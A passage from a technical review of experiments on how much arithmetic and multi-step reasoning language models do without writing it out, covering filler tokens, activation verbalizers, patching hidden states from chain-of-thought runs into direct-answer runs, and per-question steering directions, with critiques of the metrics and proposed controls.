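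Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on premises in shuffled order. Accuracy fell to 87% on three steps, 57% on four and 43% on five, even when the test premises were in the right order. The errors were consistent with the model stringing the numbers together with their signs, a shortcut that can fail when a variable comes after a minus sign. For m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22, the shortcut gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. If the middle equation is z = 11 − m, the right answer is still 22, but the shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. On five-step problems, the shuffled-order model scored 92% when no variable came after a minus sign, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. The last score is about what guessing among 23 values would give.

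Large models showed a similar weakness. When GPT-4o answered directly, its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of equations that subtract a variable rose from none to two. It did better on nine-step problems with no such equation than on three-step problems with two. Lin and colleagues didn't examine GPT-4o's activations, so the shortcut is an inference from its errors, and models released since 2024 may behave differently.

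Even so, the finding affects the choice of test problems. A model can solve Janet's "16 − 3 − 4" by combining the numbers in order. That shortcut fails if the question is how many more eggs she would need to sell 20, which requires 20 − (16 − 3 − 4). A direct-answer baseline that averages over both kinds of question hides this difference. An intervention that succeeds only on the first kind may have merely triggered the shortcut.

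### What recent models can do without writing

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested how accurately about 20 models answer two sets of problems directly, without writing any reasoning first. The first set consists of generated expressions with five to seven nested operations on integers from −99 to 99. The second consists of 907 fairly easy competition problems, such as counting the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the competition problems when answering directly and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o solved 19.2% when answering directly.

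Greenblatt had to assemble the competition set because better-known ones were unsuitable. Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without reasoning on past papers of two American contests and a standard collection of competition problems, and its success bore no relation to the difficulty of the problem, which suggests it had memorised answers. An experimenter who uses a famous benchmark should therefore check that direct accuracy falls as problems get harder, because if it doesn't, the direct-answer baseline measures recall.

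The newest results are from Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), who tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They used nested arithmetic built like Greenblatt's and four-digit multiplication. They ran each task with no filler and with the numbers 1 to 100 inserted before the answer. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, direct | With filler | Four-digit multiplication, direct | With filler |
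|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

(An asterisk marks models whose interface doesn't let an experimenter insert text into the start of the reply.)

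Opus 4.5's direct score on nested arithmetic is within about a point of Greenblatt's 46.8%. GPT-5.5 has no room to improve on either task, so testing interventions on models that strong requires longer expressions. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 may be unreliable. Its standard error with filler is 3.1 points, which at 91.7% accuracy corresponds to about 80 answers, while the 1.6 points given for Opus 4.5 corresponds to 1,000. Models marked with an asterisk have to write the filler themselves, and the scored replies may be a small, unrepresentative sample.

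Direct scores obtained through a commercial service also depend on how the provider runs the model. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of the multiplications right through one such service and 90.6% when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A filler is a string, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 … 100", placed between the question and the answer. It is identical for every question, so it can't contain a subtotal. But the model computes hidden states at every filler position and can use them when it produces the answer. If accuracy rises, the cause can't be information about the problem in the added text, which makes filler a useful control.

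Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. In a model with L layers, m filler tokens add m × L hidden states, but that chain is still L layers long. With m written tokens, it can reach about m × L layers.

On the competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.0%, and stating the problem five times raised it to 51.2%. Each closed about 13% of the gap to the model's score with written reasoning. The prompt explained that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, so Greenblatt also tested whether this explanation was responsible for the gain. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% with the explanation but no filler and 50.4% with filler but no explanation, so the gain came from the filler tokens themselves.

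Repeating the question is more reliable than adding filler, especially for weaker models, though it adds text about the problem. On nested arithmetic, stating the problem ten times raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 68.3%, while filler lowered it to 31.8%. Neither method improved GPT-4o's accuracy.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides evidence that models calculate at filler positions. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations in which one value leads to the next. Its accuracy was 31.1% when it answered directly and 61.0% with filler dots before the answer. To see what the filler positions held, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and shows which tokens that state makes most likely. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another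 through the layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. In a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to spread the ordinary single pass over more positions, while a written chain seems to work differently.

Brauer and colleagues then transplanted the cached states at the filler positions from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The donor problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it gave the donor problem's answer in only 6.4%. The filler states therefore affect the answer but don't determine it alone.

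Not every gain from filler comes from extra calculation. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, and the filler still helped. Those positions could not have computed anything about the particular problem, so the filler must have helped by shifting attention or positions. With lists of animals or fruits as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model dropped the short answer format and wrote at length. The effect also depends on the task, since the filler that nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's score on equations made no measurable difference on Greenblatt's nested arithmetic (16.7% and 18.0%).

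A filler baseline should include more than one type of filler, each about as long as the text that the intervention makes the model write. Many small models gain nothing from filler, so their filler baseline will match their direct baseline.

### Putting unwritten reasoning into words

The logit lens can show a number, but not why the model computed it. *Activation verbalizers* are language models trained to describe another model's hidden state in sentences. In one design, the verbalizer receives a single hidden state, without the prompt or the answer, and writes a description. A second model reconstructs the state from that description, and training rewards accurate reconstructions. Ideally, a description of the state just before a direct answer would read like the chain of thought the model didn't write.

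So far the descriptions fall well short of that. Researchers tried openly available verbalizers for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on Greenblatt's competition problems. The verbalizers described the hidden state at the last position before the answer, about two thirds of the way up the layers. Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. Before those answers, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at a calculation that might lead to the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of thought. Before the 78 wrong answers, the figures were 14% and about 1%. The descriptions were also inaccurate. For all three verbalizers, when the researchers varied one number in a problem, the average of the resulting states was closer to each state than the version rebuilt from its description. Changing a number in a problem therefore changes the state by less than the verbalizers' typical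 error.

A coherent description can also be made up. A related tool answers questions about the hidden states of Qwen3 8B. Given the states at the tokens of the problem, it reliably produced a convincing solution that ended in the correct answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen3 had got the question badly wrong. The tool most likely recovered the problem from the states and solved it, in which case its text describes its own solution, not Qwen3's.

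The same worry applies to the three verbalizers that write descriptions without a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the hidden state could be rebuilt from the best of ten as accurately as from the real description. In one promising case, a description linked Gemma's wrong answer to a specific confusion about prime numbers. Editing that mistake out of the description and steering Gemma with the resulting change produced the correct answer. But Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without seeing the description, and steering vectors made the same way from other problems also corrected Gemma's answer 17% of the time.

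## Moving hidden states from a reasoning run into a direct-answer run

Filler tokens give a model more room to compute before it answers, but they carry nothing over from a worked solution. Mehrafarin and colleagues took a single hidden state from a run in which the model wrote out its steps, patched it into a run in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately, and checked whether the answer was right. For 99.5% of GSM8K's test questions, at least one such patch led Llama 3.1 8B to the correct answer, whereas the model gets only 84.6% right when it writes its steps. To tell whether its hidden states contain solutions that its writing misses, we need to know how many patches the researchers tried for each question and what the model wrote after each one.

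### One patched run

Each patch copies the hidden state from one token of the written chain, such as "ducks", "eats" or "=" in the problem about Janet, and overwrites the state at the same layer in the last position of the direct-answer prompt. The model then generates text as usual, and the last number in the output counts as its answer.

The researchers repeated this for every token of the chain, at every second layer plus the last. In their follow-up study, Mehrafarin and Konstas report an average of 172 chain tokens per GSM8K question for Llama. With about 16 layers, that is about 2,750 patched runs per question and more than three million for the test set.

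In a trial on 64 questions, they patched into every position of the prompt and measured how far each patch lowered the probability of the model's original answer. They chose the last position because the drop was largest there. This criterion finds where a patch most disrupts the direct answer, which may not be where it helps most.

### Three ways of counting successes

A patch *succeeds* if the output ends in the correct number. Mehrafarin and colleagues turn these outcomes into three measures.

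*Patch recoverability* is the share of questions for which at least one patch succeeds, at any token and any layer:

recoverability = (questions with at least one successful patch) / (all questions)

*Patch success density* describes a single question. It is the share of that question's patches that succeed:

density(s) = (successful patches for question s) / (all patches for question s)

*Patch success rate* compares groups of patches, such as all patches at layer 17 or all patches from verbs. For a group G, it is

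rate(G) = average over questions of (successful patches in G) / (all patches in G)

Taking the share within each question first gives a question with a short chain the same weight as one with a long chain.

| Model | Direct answer | Written chain | Patch recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

Recoverability isn't directly comparable with the baselines, because it scores each question by the best of about 2,750 attempts, while each baseline uses only one. Putting it into the formula for the share of the gap recovered would give (99.5 − 8.7) / (84.6 − 8.7), or 120%, for Llama, which would imply that one vector helps more than the whole chain it came from.

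The success rate is fairer to compare with the baselines. Averaged over the whole chain, it is about 26% for Llama and 29% for Qwen, roughly what an experimenter would get by picking one token and one layer at random for each question. By this measure, patching closes 23% of the gap for Llama and 13% for Qwen, though a well-chosen location should do better.

### Where the successful patches come from

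Mehrafarin and colleagues found that the best sources for a patch were not the tokens where results appear, and that early tokens did better than late ones. We would expect the opposite if a patch worked by delivering a number the model had already computed.

They used a grammatical parser and a set of rules to label each chain token by its role. The table gives the success rate for patches from tokens in seven of the twelve roles.

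| Role of the chain token | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb ("eats") | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Person or thing in the problem ("Janet", "ducks") | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Number outside a calculation ("18" in "answer: 18") | 32.3% | 17.6% |
| No special role ("the", "for") | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Result of a step ("13" in "16 − 3 = 13") | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Operator ("−") | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Number going into a calculation ("16" and "3") | 13.2% | 11.5% |

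Patches from results succeed less than half as often as patches from verbs. The rules mislabel some tokens, but these errors are unlikely to produce differences this large in both models. Llama's high rate for numbers outside a calculation is an exception, which occurs because many of those numbers are the final answer.

The success rate also falls when the hidden state comes from later in the chain. For Llama it is 33.6% in the first quarter, about 25% in the second and third, and 22.0% in the last. Qwen's rate falls from 36.0% to 23.2%. In the first quarter of Janet's chain, the model has perhaps stated that the ducks lay 16 eggs and begun the first subtraction, so the text is not yet close to the answer, 18. The study concludes that the model encodes the most useful information early in its reasoning. The figures also fit another reading, in which a state from the start of a solution makes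 the model begin a solution and a state from the end makes it finish one.

Layers matter less than token roles. Llama's success rate is 19.6% in the early layers, 31.4% in the middle and 30.0% in the late ones, with a peak of 32.7% at layer 17. In Yan's experiments on Llama 3, the last position also finished collecting the numbers for a sum at layer 17. The match may be a coincidence, because the middle layers as a group do almost as well. Qwen's rate keeps rising with depth, reaching 35.3% at the last of its 28 layers.

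Patches work better when the chain they come from is correct. In the study, Llama's chain was right for 1,108 questions and wrong for 211. The wrong chains had a mean success density of 12.6% and a median of 8.1%. The overall average implies a mean of about 29% for the correct ones. A random question with a correct chain has a higher density than a random question with a wrong chain 82% of the time. All but six of the 211 questions with wrong chains had at least one successful patch.

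Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that failing chains contain the information needed for the right answer, but only in scattered states that other states outweigh. Difficulty probably also accounts for part of the difference. A model is more likely to write a wrong chain for a hard question, and a patched run that has to work out the same question is also more likely to fail. Comparing right and wrong chains sampled for the same question would hold difficulty constant.

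### One success among 2,750 tries

Suppose that each patch had the same small chance s of producing the right number and that the n patches for a question were independent. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − s)^n

With n = 2,750, this comes to 94% if s = 0.1% and 99.6% if s = 0.2%. The second figure is about the same as the recoverability that the study reports, so a procedure that succeeds in only 0.2% of attempts could get a nearly perfect score.

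Patches are not independent. Neighbouring tokens and layers have similar hidden states, and a hard question lowers every patch's chance of success. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which studies repeated sampling of written answers, shows that the formula overestimates real scores under such correlation. The 94% therefore illustrates how easily high recoverability can arise, but doesn't estimate how much luck contributed here.

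Researchers who sample many answers from a model face the same problem. They often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) argues that on problems with numerical answers, this measure increasingly reflects chance as k grows. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, Qwen2.5 7B got every question right at least once in 8,192 attempts per question. GSM8K's answers are more varied, but many are small whole numbers, and both the question and the chain contain plausible candidates.

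Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a question as solved only if at least a fraction τ of the attempts succeed. Among the questions with wrong chains, 97% had at least one successful patch. The median density of successful patches was 8.1%, so only half of these questions would count as solved if τ were set at 8.1%.

The same median also supports the study. For half of the questions with wrong chains, more than 220 patches succeeded, which is too many to be a few lucky hits. Recovery also doesn't depend on searching all the layers. When Mehrafarin and Konstas patched Llama at layer 29 alone, with 172 tries per question, 26% of the patches succeeded and 97% of the questions had at least one success. On a set of multi-step arithmetic expressions, Llama solves 66% of the questions with written steps and almost none without. Only 11% of patches succeeded on this set, but 99% of the questions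 had at least one success.

The large number of successes must have a common cause. Either many of the hidden states contain the solution, or many of the patches only make the model start writing, and it then solves the problem in the text.

### What the model writes after the patch

Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's outputs into seven types. The table shows how common each type was (averaged over the four quarters of the chain), how often it ended in the right number, and how many questions had at least one successful patch of that type.

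| Output after the patch | Share of outputs | Success rate | Questions with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written steps | 15% | 62.5% | 99.0% |
| Equations only | 18% | 51.8% | 97.0% |
| Abbreviated reasoning | 7% | 36.6% | 94.2% |
| Answer only, under ten tokens | 40% | 10.8% | 92.7% |
| Text without an answer | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise | 4% | 3.0% | 29.2% |
| Nothing | 9% | 0% | 0% |

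Multiplying the first two columns shows that about 83% of the successes came from outputs with written reasoning or equations, and about 17% from outputs that gave only an answer.

Answer-only outputs succeed 10.8% of the time, barely above the 8.7% that Llama gets without a patch. The difference comes from patches taken from the last quarter of the chain, where answer-only outputs succeed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.1%, 8.4% and 8.8% for the first, second and third quarters. By the last quarter, the model has often worked out or written down the final result, so a hidden state from there could plausibly contain it. Patches from earlier in the chain do no better than the direct prompt alone unless the model writes more than the answer.

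The contrast is sharper under answer-only scoring, which counts a patch as a failure if it leads to written steps. About 40% of Llama's outputs were answer-only and 10.8% of those were right, so a typical patch would score 4.3%, half the direct-answer baseline. A patch from the last quarter of the chain would score 7.4%, still below the baseline. This test is harsh, because a patch may have held the answer and still led the model to write out steps. Even so, there is little evidence that a single hidden state usually carries a finished answer into the direct run.

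The study argues from the last column of the table, where answer-only outputs recover 92.7% of questions, that written reasoning is only one of several ways to the right answer. But each question had about 1,100 answer-only outputs. If those tries were independent, a success rate of 0.24% per output would be enough to reach 92.7%. The measure is so easy to satisfy that even noise, meaning fragments of symbols and repeated tokens, recovered 29.2% of the questions with about 100 outputs per question.

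One of the ten recoveries printed in the study is answer-only, and it illustrates the difficulty. James is buying birthday candles for his two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger. A pack of five candles costs $3. He needs 12 + 8 = 20 candles, or four packs, which cost $12. Llama's written chain gave a total of four candles for the two sons and ended with $6. When the researchers patched in the layer-3 state from the word "pack", the model replied "12."

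The answer is right, but 12 is also the elder son's age, which the question states. The model may have worked out the price, or the patch may have pushed it off its first answer and onto a number it had just read. With thousands of tries, some patch is likely to do the latter. Changing the numbers in the question would help show which happened. If the sons were 13 and 9, James would need 22 candles, so he would buy five packs for a total of $15. The new question wouldn't contain the number 15, so if a patch from the new chain again produced the right answer, that would be much better evidence that the model had worked out the price.

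In the other nine examples, the patched run writes out some working. In one, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. Llama's original chain misplaced a decimal point, taking 145% of 200 to be 29, and ended with a total of 229 fruits. After a patch from the word "find", the model wrote a new solution in which 45% of 200 is 90, the pears come to 290 and the total is 490. The patched vector need not have held any of these three numbers, because the model worked through the problem again without the error, as it might have done in a second written chain.

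In five of the ten examples, the output begins with the word whose state the researchers had patched: "find", "need", "Rate", "splitting" and "increases". Those five patches were all at layer 13 or above, while the patches in the other five examples were at layer 11 or below. The states from the higher layers seem to have carried over the word that the model was about to write in its chain.

A patch at the last layer can affect only which token the model selects next. No layers remain above it, and later tokens can't use the patched vector because the key-value cache for that position comes from the states below the patch. The example with "increases" is a patch at layer 32, Llama's last. In that problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The patched run began "increases the value of the house to $200,000" and went on to the right profit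 of $70,000. Once the model had selected its first token, the run was the same as if someone had typed that token at the start of the reply.

This matters most for Qwen, whose success rate is highest at its last layer. There, 35.3% of patches succeeded, but the patched vector contributed only the choice of one token, and the model worked out the rest in the text it wrote. A patch at Llama's layer 17 could contribute more, because the 15 layers above it can still use the vector. To measure how much more, an experimenter could start the direct reply with the same first word and see how often the model then answers correctly.

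The results by token role fit this account, since a reply that opens with a verb tends to continue as a sentence, while one that opens with a number can stop there. Patches from verbs led to full written steps 30.4% of the time, and more than 60% of those outputs were correct. Patches from operators led to bare equations 42.5% of the time, and patches from numbers led to answer-only outputs 69% to 81% of the time.

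Mehrafarin and colleagues also stress that the recovered outputs can be short. Among outputs of fewer than 50 tokens, patches from each quarter of the chain recovered at least 94% of the questions, while the ordinary chain solved none within that length. With fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the first quarter recovered 80.5% and patches from the last quarter recovered 94.5%. Here too, a question counts as recovered if any one of many attempts succeeds. Both limits are also long enough to fit the two equations that solve Janet's problem.

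### How much depends on the content of the vector

A patch might also work because any large disturbance at the last position breaks the model's habit of answering at once. To test this, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced each saved state h with a vector of the same length that pointed partly in a random direction:

h′ = ‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, ĥ is its direction, and û is a random direction perpendicular to ĥ. The patch is unchanged at α = 1, while at α = 0 it keeps none of its original direction and serves as a norm-matched random control.

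The researchers ran this test on 100 questions, using only the patches that had already succeeded, about 65,000 in total. When α fell to 0.75, 82.5% of the patches still worked. The share was 67.0% at 0.5, 33.3% at 0.25, and 20.7% with fully random vectors. This steady fall is good evidence that the direction of the vector matters, since the size of the disturbance was the same throughout. The researchers attribute roughly a fifth of the effect to disturbance in general and the rest to the content of the state.

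That division is less certain than the fall itself, because the control covers only patches that had worked, which makes its starting value 100% by construction. Mehrafarin and colleagues left out the failed patches because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. But recoverability includes chance successes from real states, so the control needs to include those from random vectors too.

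The published control doesn't measure how often random vectors succeed where real states failed, and that number could change the comparison considerably. Real states succeeded in about 24% of all patches for these 100 questions (65,000 of about 275,000). If random vectors never succeeded where real states failed, their success rate over all patches would be about 5%. If they succeeded just as often there as where real states worked, it would be 20.7%, almost as high as for real states. The true figure is probably in between, because the patches that worked with real states come disproportionately from easier questions.

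The control also doesn't give the recoverability of random vectors, which is the figure to compare with 99.5%. Keeping 20.7% of 65,000 patches leaves about 13,500 successes, an average of 135 per question. If these were spread over all the questions, random vectors would also have a recoverability close to 100%. But they could be concentrated in a few questions. Llama answers about nine questions in a hundred correctly without a patch, and nine questions have nearly 25,000 patches in total, so the questions the model could already answer might account for every random success.

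Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, compared real and random vectors without first selecting the patches that had worked. Tai added a misleading riddle or worked examples with wrong answers to GSM8K prompts, and kept the problems that a model solved only without the addition. As the model generated its first token, Tai replaced the hidden state at one layer, chosen beforehand on other problems. The replacement was that layer's state from the run without the addition, a state from another layer of that run, random noise of matching spread, or a vector of zeros. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly, on 100 problems per row.

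| Model and misleading material | Real state | Random vector | Zeros | State from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, riddle | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, riddle | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong examples | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |

With the riddles, random vectors worked about as well as real states. With the wrong examples, real states did 18 points better (95% interval 8 to 28), although that row is based on only one set of random vectors. Without the other columns, 45% and 70% would both look like successful transfers of a solution.

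Random vectors can probably correct an answer more easily in Tai's setting than in a direct-answer run. Tai prompts the model to solve problems step by step, so if a vector disrupts a misleading line of reasoning, the model can still write out a correct one. In a direct-answer run, the vector has to either make the model write out its reasoning or supply the number itself. Tai's rates therefore can't substitute for the missing direct-answer rates, but they show that real and random vectors can perform equally well even where patching clearly changes the answer.

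Even with a full random control, it would be unclear why real states beat random ones, because a random vector lacks both the arithmetic from the chain and whatever makes a model begin a sentence with "find". One observation in the study favours the arithmetic explanation. Even among outputs with full written steps, patches from numbers succeed less often than patches from verbs, so the source of the state seems to affect how good the new steps are as well as whether the model writes any. However, the first word of the reply could produce the same difference, because a solution that opens with a number from the middle of the chain has skipped the steps before it.

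The firmest results from Mehrafarin and colleagues are averages over patches, because they don't depend on finding a patch that works. For Llama, patches from the first quarter of the chain succeeded 33.6% of the time on average, nearly four times the direct-answer baseline. About 22% of the patches from that quarter made the model write full steps, and 67% of those outputs were right. Patching in a single vector can therefore make the model write steps despite an instruction not to, and the model often solves the problem once it is writing. The patched states always came from the same question, so it is harder to tell whether they have to. Mehrafarin and Konstas took up this point when they used the outcomes of such patches to build a separate direction for each question.

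## Building a direction for each question from its own reasoning run

When hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B's written chain of thought are patched into its direct-answer run on GSM8K, about a quarter of them lead it to the right answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas combine the states that worked and those that didn't into one vector per question. When they turn the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along that vector, Llama's mean accuracy over 25 tasks rises from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it writes out its steps. Its replies average 19 tokens, against 197 for the written chains. The researchers need the correct answer to build the vector, so it doesn't contain only what the model worked out, and these figures aren't strong evidence that hidden states hold more than the text.

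### From patch outcomes to a vector

The 9,120 questions come from GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer) and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems in logic, language and common sense. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas patch every state of a written chain into the direct-answer run, as in the earlier study, but only at three late layers. Most of their results come from layer 29 of 32 in Llama and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

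A state is *recovering* if the patched run gives the correct answer, and *failed* if it gives a wrong answer or none. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's are recovering. Let R be the set of recovering states for one question and F the set of failed ones. The two means are

c⁺ = (sum of the states in R) / (number of states in R)

c⁻ = (sum of the states in F) / (number of states in F)

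and the direction is the recovering mean minus half the failed mean:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

The researchers then change the last state z of the direct prompt once, before the model generates anything:

z ← ‖z‖ × d / ‖d‖

The new state has the length of the old one but points along d. The model generates from there as usual.

Subtracting half the failed mean matters because the two means are similar, only about 27° apart on Llama. If m is their midpoint and δ is the difference c⁺ − c⁻, then c⁺ is m + 0.5δ, and d points in the same direction as m + 1.5δ. The subtraction therefore triples the weight of the difference between recovering and failed states, relative to m. Llama's accuracy is 80% with c⁺ alone, 85% with half the failed mean subtracted and 83% with three quarters subtracted.

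The vector's length matters much less than its direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that seven models encode concepts mainly in the direction of their hidden states, although the length of those states affects how stable steering is. Mehrafarin and Konstas scaled their vectors to between half and four times their original length, and accuracy stayed between 83% and 87%.

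### What recovering states have in common

The researchers trained a linear probe for each task to check that the labels reflect something in the states themselves. Each probe predicted from a single chain state whether patching it would recover the answer, and was tested on questions it had not seen. The AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random state that recovers the answer above a random state that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. On GSM8K, it was 0.77 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

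Early states recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The researchers used two control probes to measure this effect. For the first, they gave all states at the same position the same random label, and the probe scored 0.62 on Llama. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. This probe scored 0.55, and the real probes scored higher than it did on every task.

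But shuffling also breaks the link between labels and questions. A probe that recognised easy questions, on which most patches succeed, would beat this control without separating the states within any one chain. Computing the AUROC within each chain would show whether the probes separate those states. The probes do show that success has some correlate common to many questions. That correlate can't simply be the answer, since the questions have different answers. It transfers only weakly from arithmetic to other kinds of task, where Llama's AUROCs fall to 0.55–0.60.

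### Results against the two baselines

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the tasks. "Rotated" means that the researchers pointed the direct prompt's last state along d.

| Task | Llama direct | Llama written | Llama rotated (tokens) | Qwen direct | Qwen written | Qwen rotated (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9 | 85 | 86 (39) | 20 | 90 | 83 (52) |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 82 (55) | 2 | 89 | 74 (66) |
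| Object counting | 41 | 80 | 89 (11) | 49 | 79 | 87 (12) |
| Boolean expressions | 58 | 84 | 100 (3) | 72 | 95 | 100 (2) |
| Causal judgement | 53 | 59 | 83 (10) | 56 | 55 | 86 (20) |
| Film recommendation | 63 | 53 | 86 (13) | 66 | 60 | 94 (7) |
| Mean of 25 tasks | 46 | 69 | 85 (19) | 52 | 77 | 86 (19) |

The rotation recovers 170% of the gap for Llama and 136% for Qwen based on mean accuracy across tasks, but 101% and 90% on GSM8K. For Llama, the rotation's one-point lead over written steps on GSM8K is too small to distinguish from a tie, since each accuracy has a standard error of about a point. Qwen does worse with the rotation than with written steps on six tasks. These include GSM8K, multi-step arithmetic and two versions of a task that involves tracking objects through a series of swaps, all of which take several dependent steps.

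The mean mostly reflects a different kind of task, since in 22 of the 25 tasks the model picks a lettered option or answers yes/no or true/false. Many of the largest leads over written reasoning come from these tasks, including film recommendation.

The written baseline is sound. Only 123 of Llama's 9,120 chains and one of Qwen's reached the 1,024-token cap, so truncation can't explain the result. The imbalance comes from how the directions are built. To get one direction for Llama, the researchers need a written chain and about 185 patched runs, and they check each of those runs against the correct answer. A written chain gets one attempt and no such check. The 19 tokens count only the final run.

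Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge that they need the chain and the labels to build the directions, which they use to establish what the direct prompt's hidden states *can* reach. They show that such vectors exist for most questions. But "beats chain of thought" suggests that both methods can answer a new question, and the rotation can't yet do so.

### How the correct answer can get into the direction

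Rotation could bring accuracy close to 100% even for a model that can't evaluate true-or-false expressions at all, because the labels used to build d would supply the answer. For example, half the states in any chain might make such a model print "True" when patched in, and the other half might make it print "False". When an expression is true, the "True" states are labelled as recovering and the "False" states as failed, so d points towards printing "True". When an expression is false, the labels swap and d points towards printing "False".

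Mehrafarin and Konstas did not test whether this happened, so it is an inference, but several of their results are consistent with it. On Boolean expressions, both models reach 100% with replies of two or three tokens, which leave no room for written working. Turning the state only a quarter of the way towards d raises mean accuracy from 46% to 54% on Llama and from 52% to 56% on Qwen, while replies stay at about one token, so the vector must have changed the answer directly in those replies.

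Causal judgement on Qwen is more informative. Qwen scores little better than chance on this yes-or-no task, with or without written steps. Its patches succeed 45% of the time, and the probe barely separates recovering states from failed ones (AUROC 0.52). Yet each question's own direction raises accuracy to 86%. We would expect this if the recovering states were "yes" states for some questions and "no" states for others. They would then have no common feature for a single probe to detect, but a separate direction for each question would work well. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's probes do better on the other two-answer tasks, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.79.

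Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, provide independent evidence that chain states contain particular options. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic logic problems and probed its state just before the chain named a wrong option. The probe identified that option 97% of the time, while a probe for the eventual answer did little better than chance. When they swapped in the state from just before another option, the model named that other option next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% for a state from a random position. The probe result also held, less strongly, on logical deduction problems from BIG-Bench Hard, which are among the 25 tasks. The result reversed for Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, where the eventual answer was easier to read from the state than the next option. In both cases the chain's states indicate specific options, which can be sorted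 into right and wrong with an answer key.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found that a similarly built vector pushed a model towards one label. Their small Llama model never recognised contradictions. They subtracted the mean state of failures from the mean state of successes, and the resulting vector seemed to fix this completely when they applied it only to contradictions. When they applied it to problems that the model already got 99.6% right, accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now called most of them contradictions. This drop revealed the push towards one label because the vector was the same for every problem. A direction built separately for each question can push towards the right label every time, so it would not cause such a drop.

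The failed mean is weaker evidence than it seems. In Hyperbaton, the model has to pick which of two sentences puts its adjectives in the right order. Llama gets 74% right when it answers directly and 0% when the researchers rotate its state towards the failed mean. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0% could mean that the rotation pushes Llama towards the wrong sentence. It could also mean that the rotation just stops Llama from answering, since a reply without a readable option counts as wrong. Counting how many replies name the wrong option would distinguish the two explanations.

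The answer can also enter a direction legitimately, since a chain that works out the answer may hold it in its later states, and their average would then transfer something the model computed. The labels matter most where the model had no correct answer to transfer. Llama fails 1,867 questions under both prompts, and the rotation gets 1,192 of them (64%) right. Those recoveries make up 13% of all questions, close to the 16-point lead over written chains. Some may come from sound partial work in a chain that later went wrong, but finding the states that contained that work required the correct answer.

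### Tests that would separate an answer from a way of solving

The most direct check is to build a direction towards a wrong answer. For each question, the experimenter picks a wrong answer that some patches produce, labels the states used in those patches as recovering and all others as failed, and computes d as before. If the model then gives that wrong answer about as often as it gave the right one in the original experiment, the direction carries whichever answer the labels select. The wrong answers should have about as many states labelled as recovering as the right ones had, because an average over two or three states is noisier than one over fifty.

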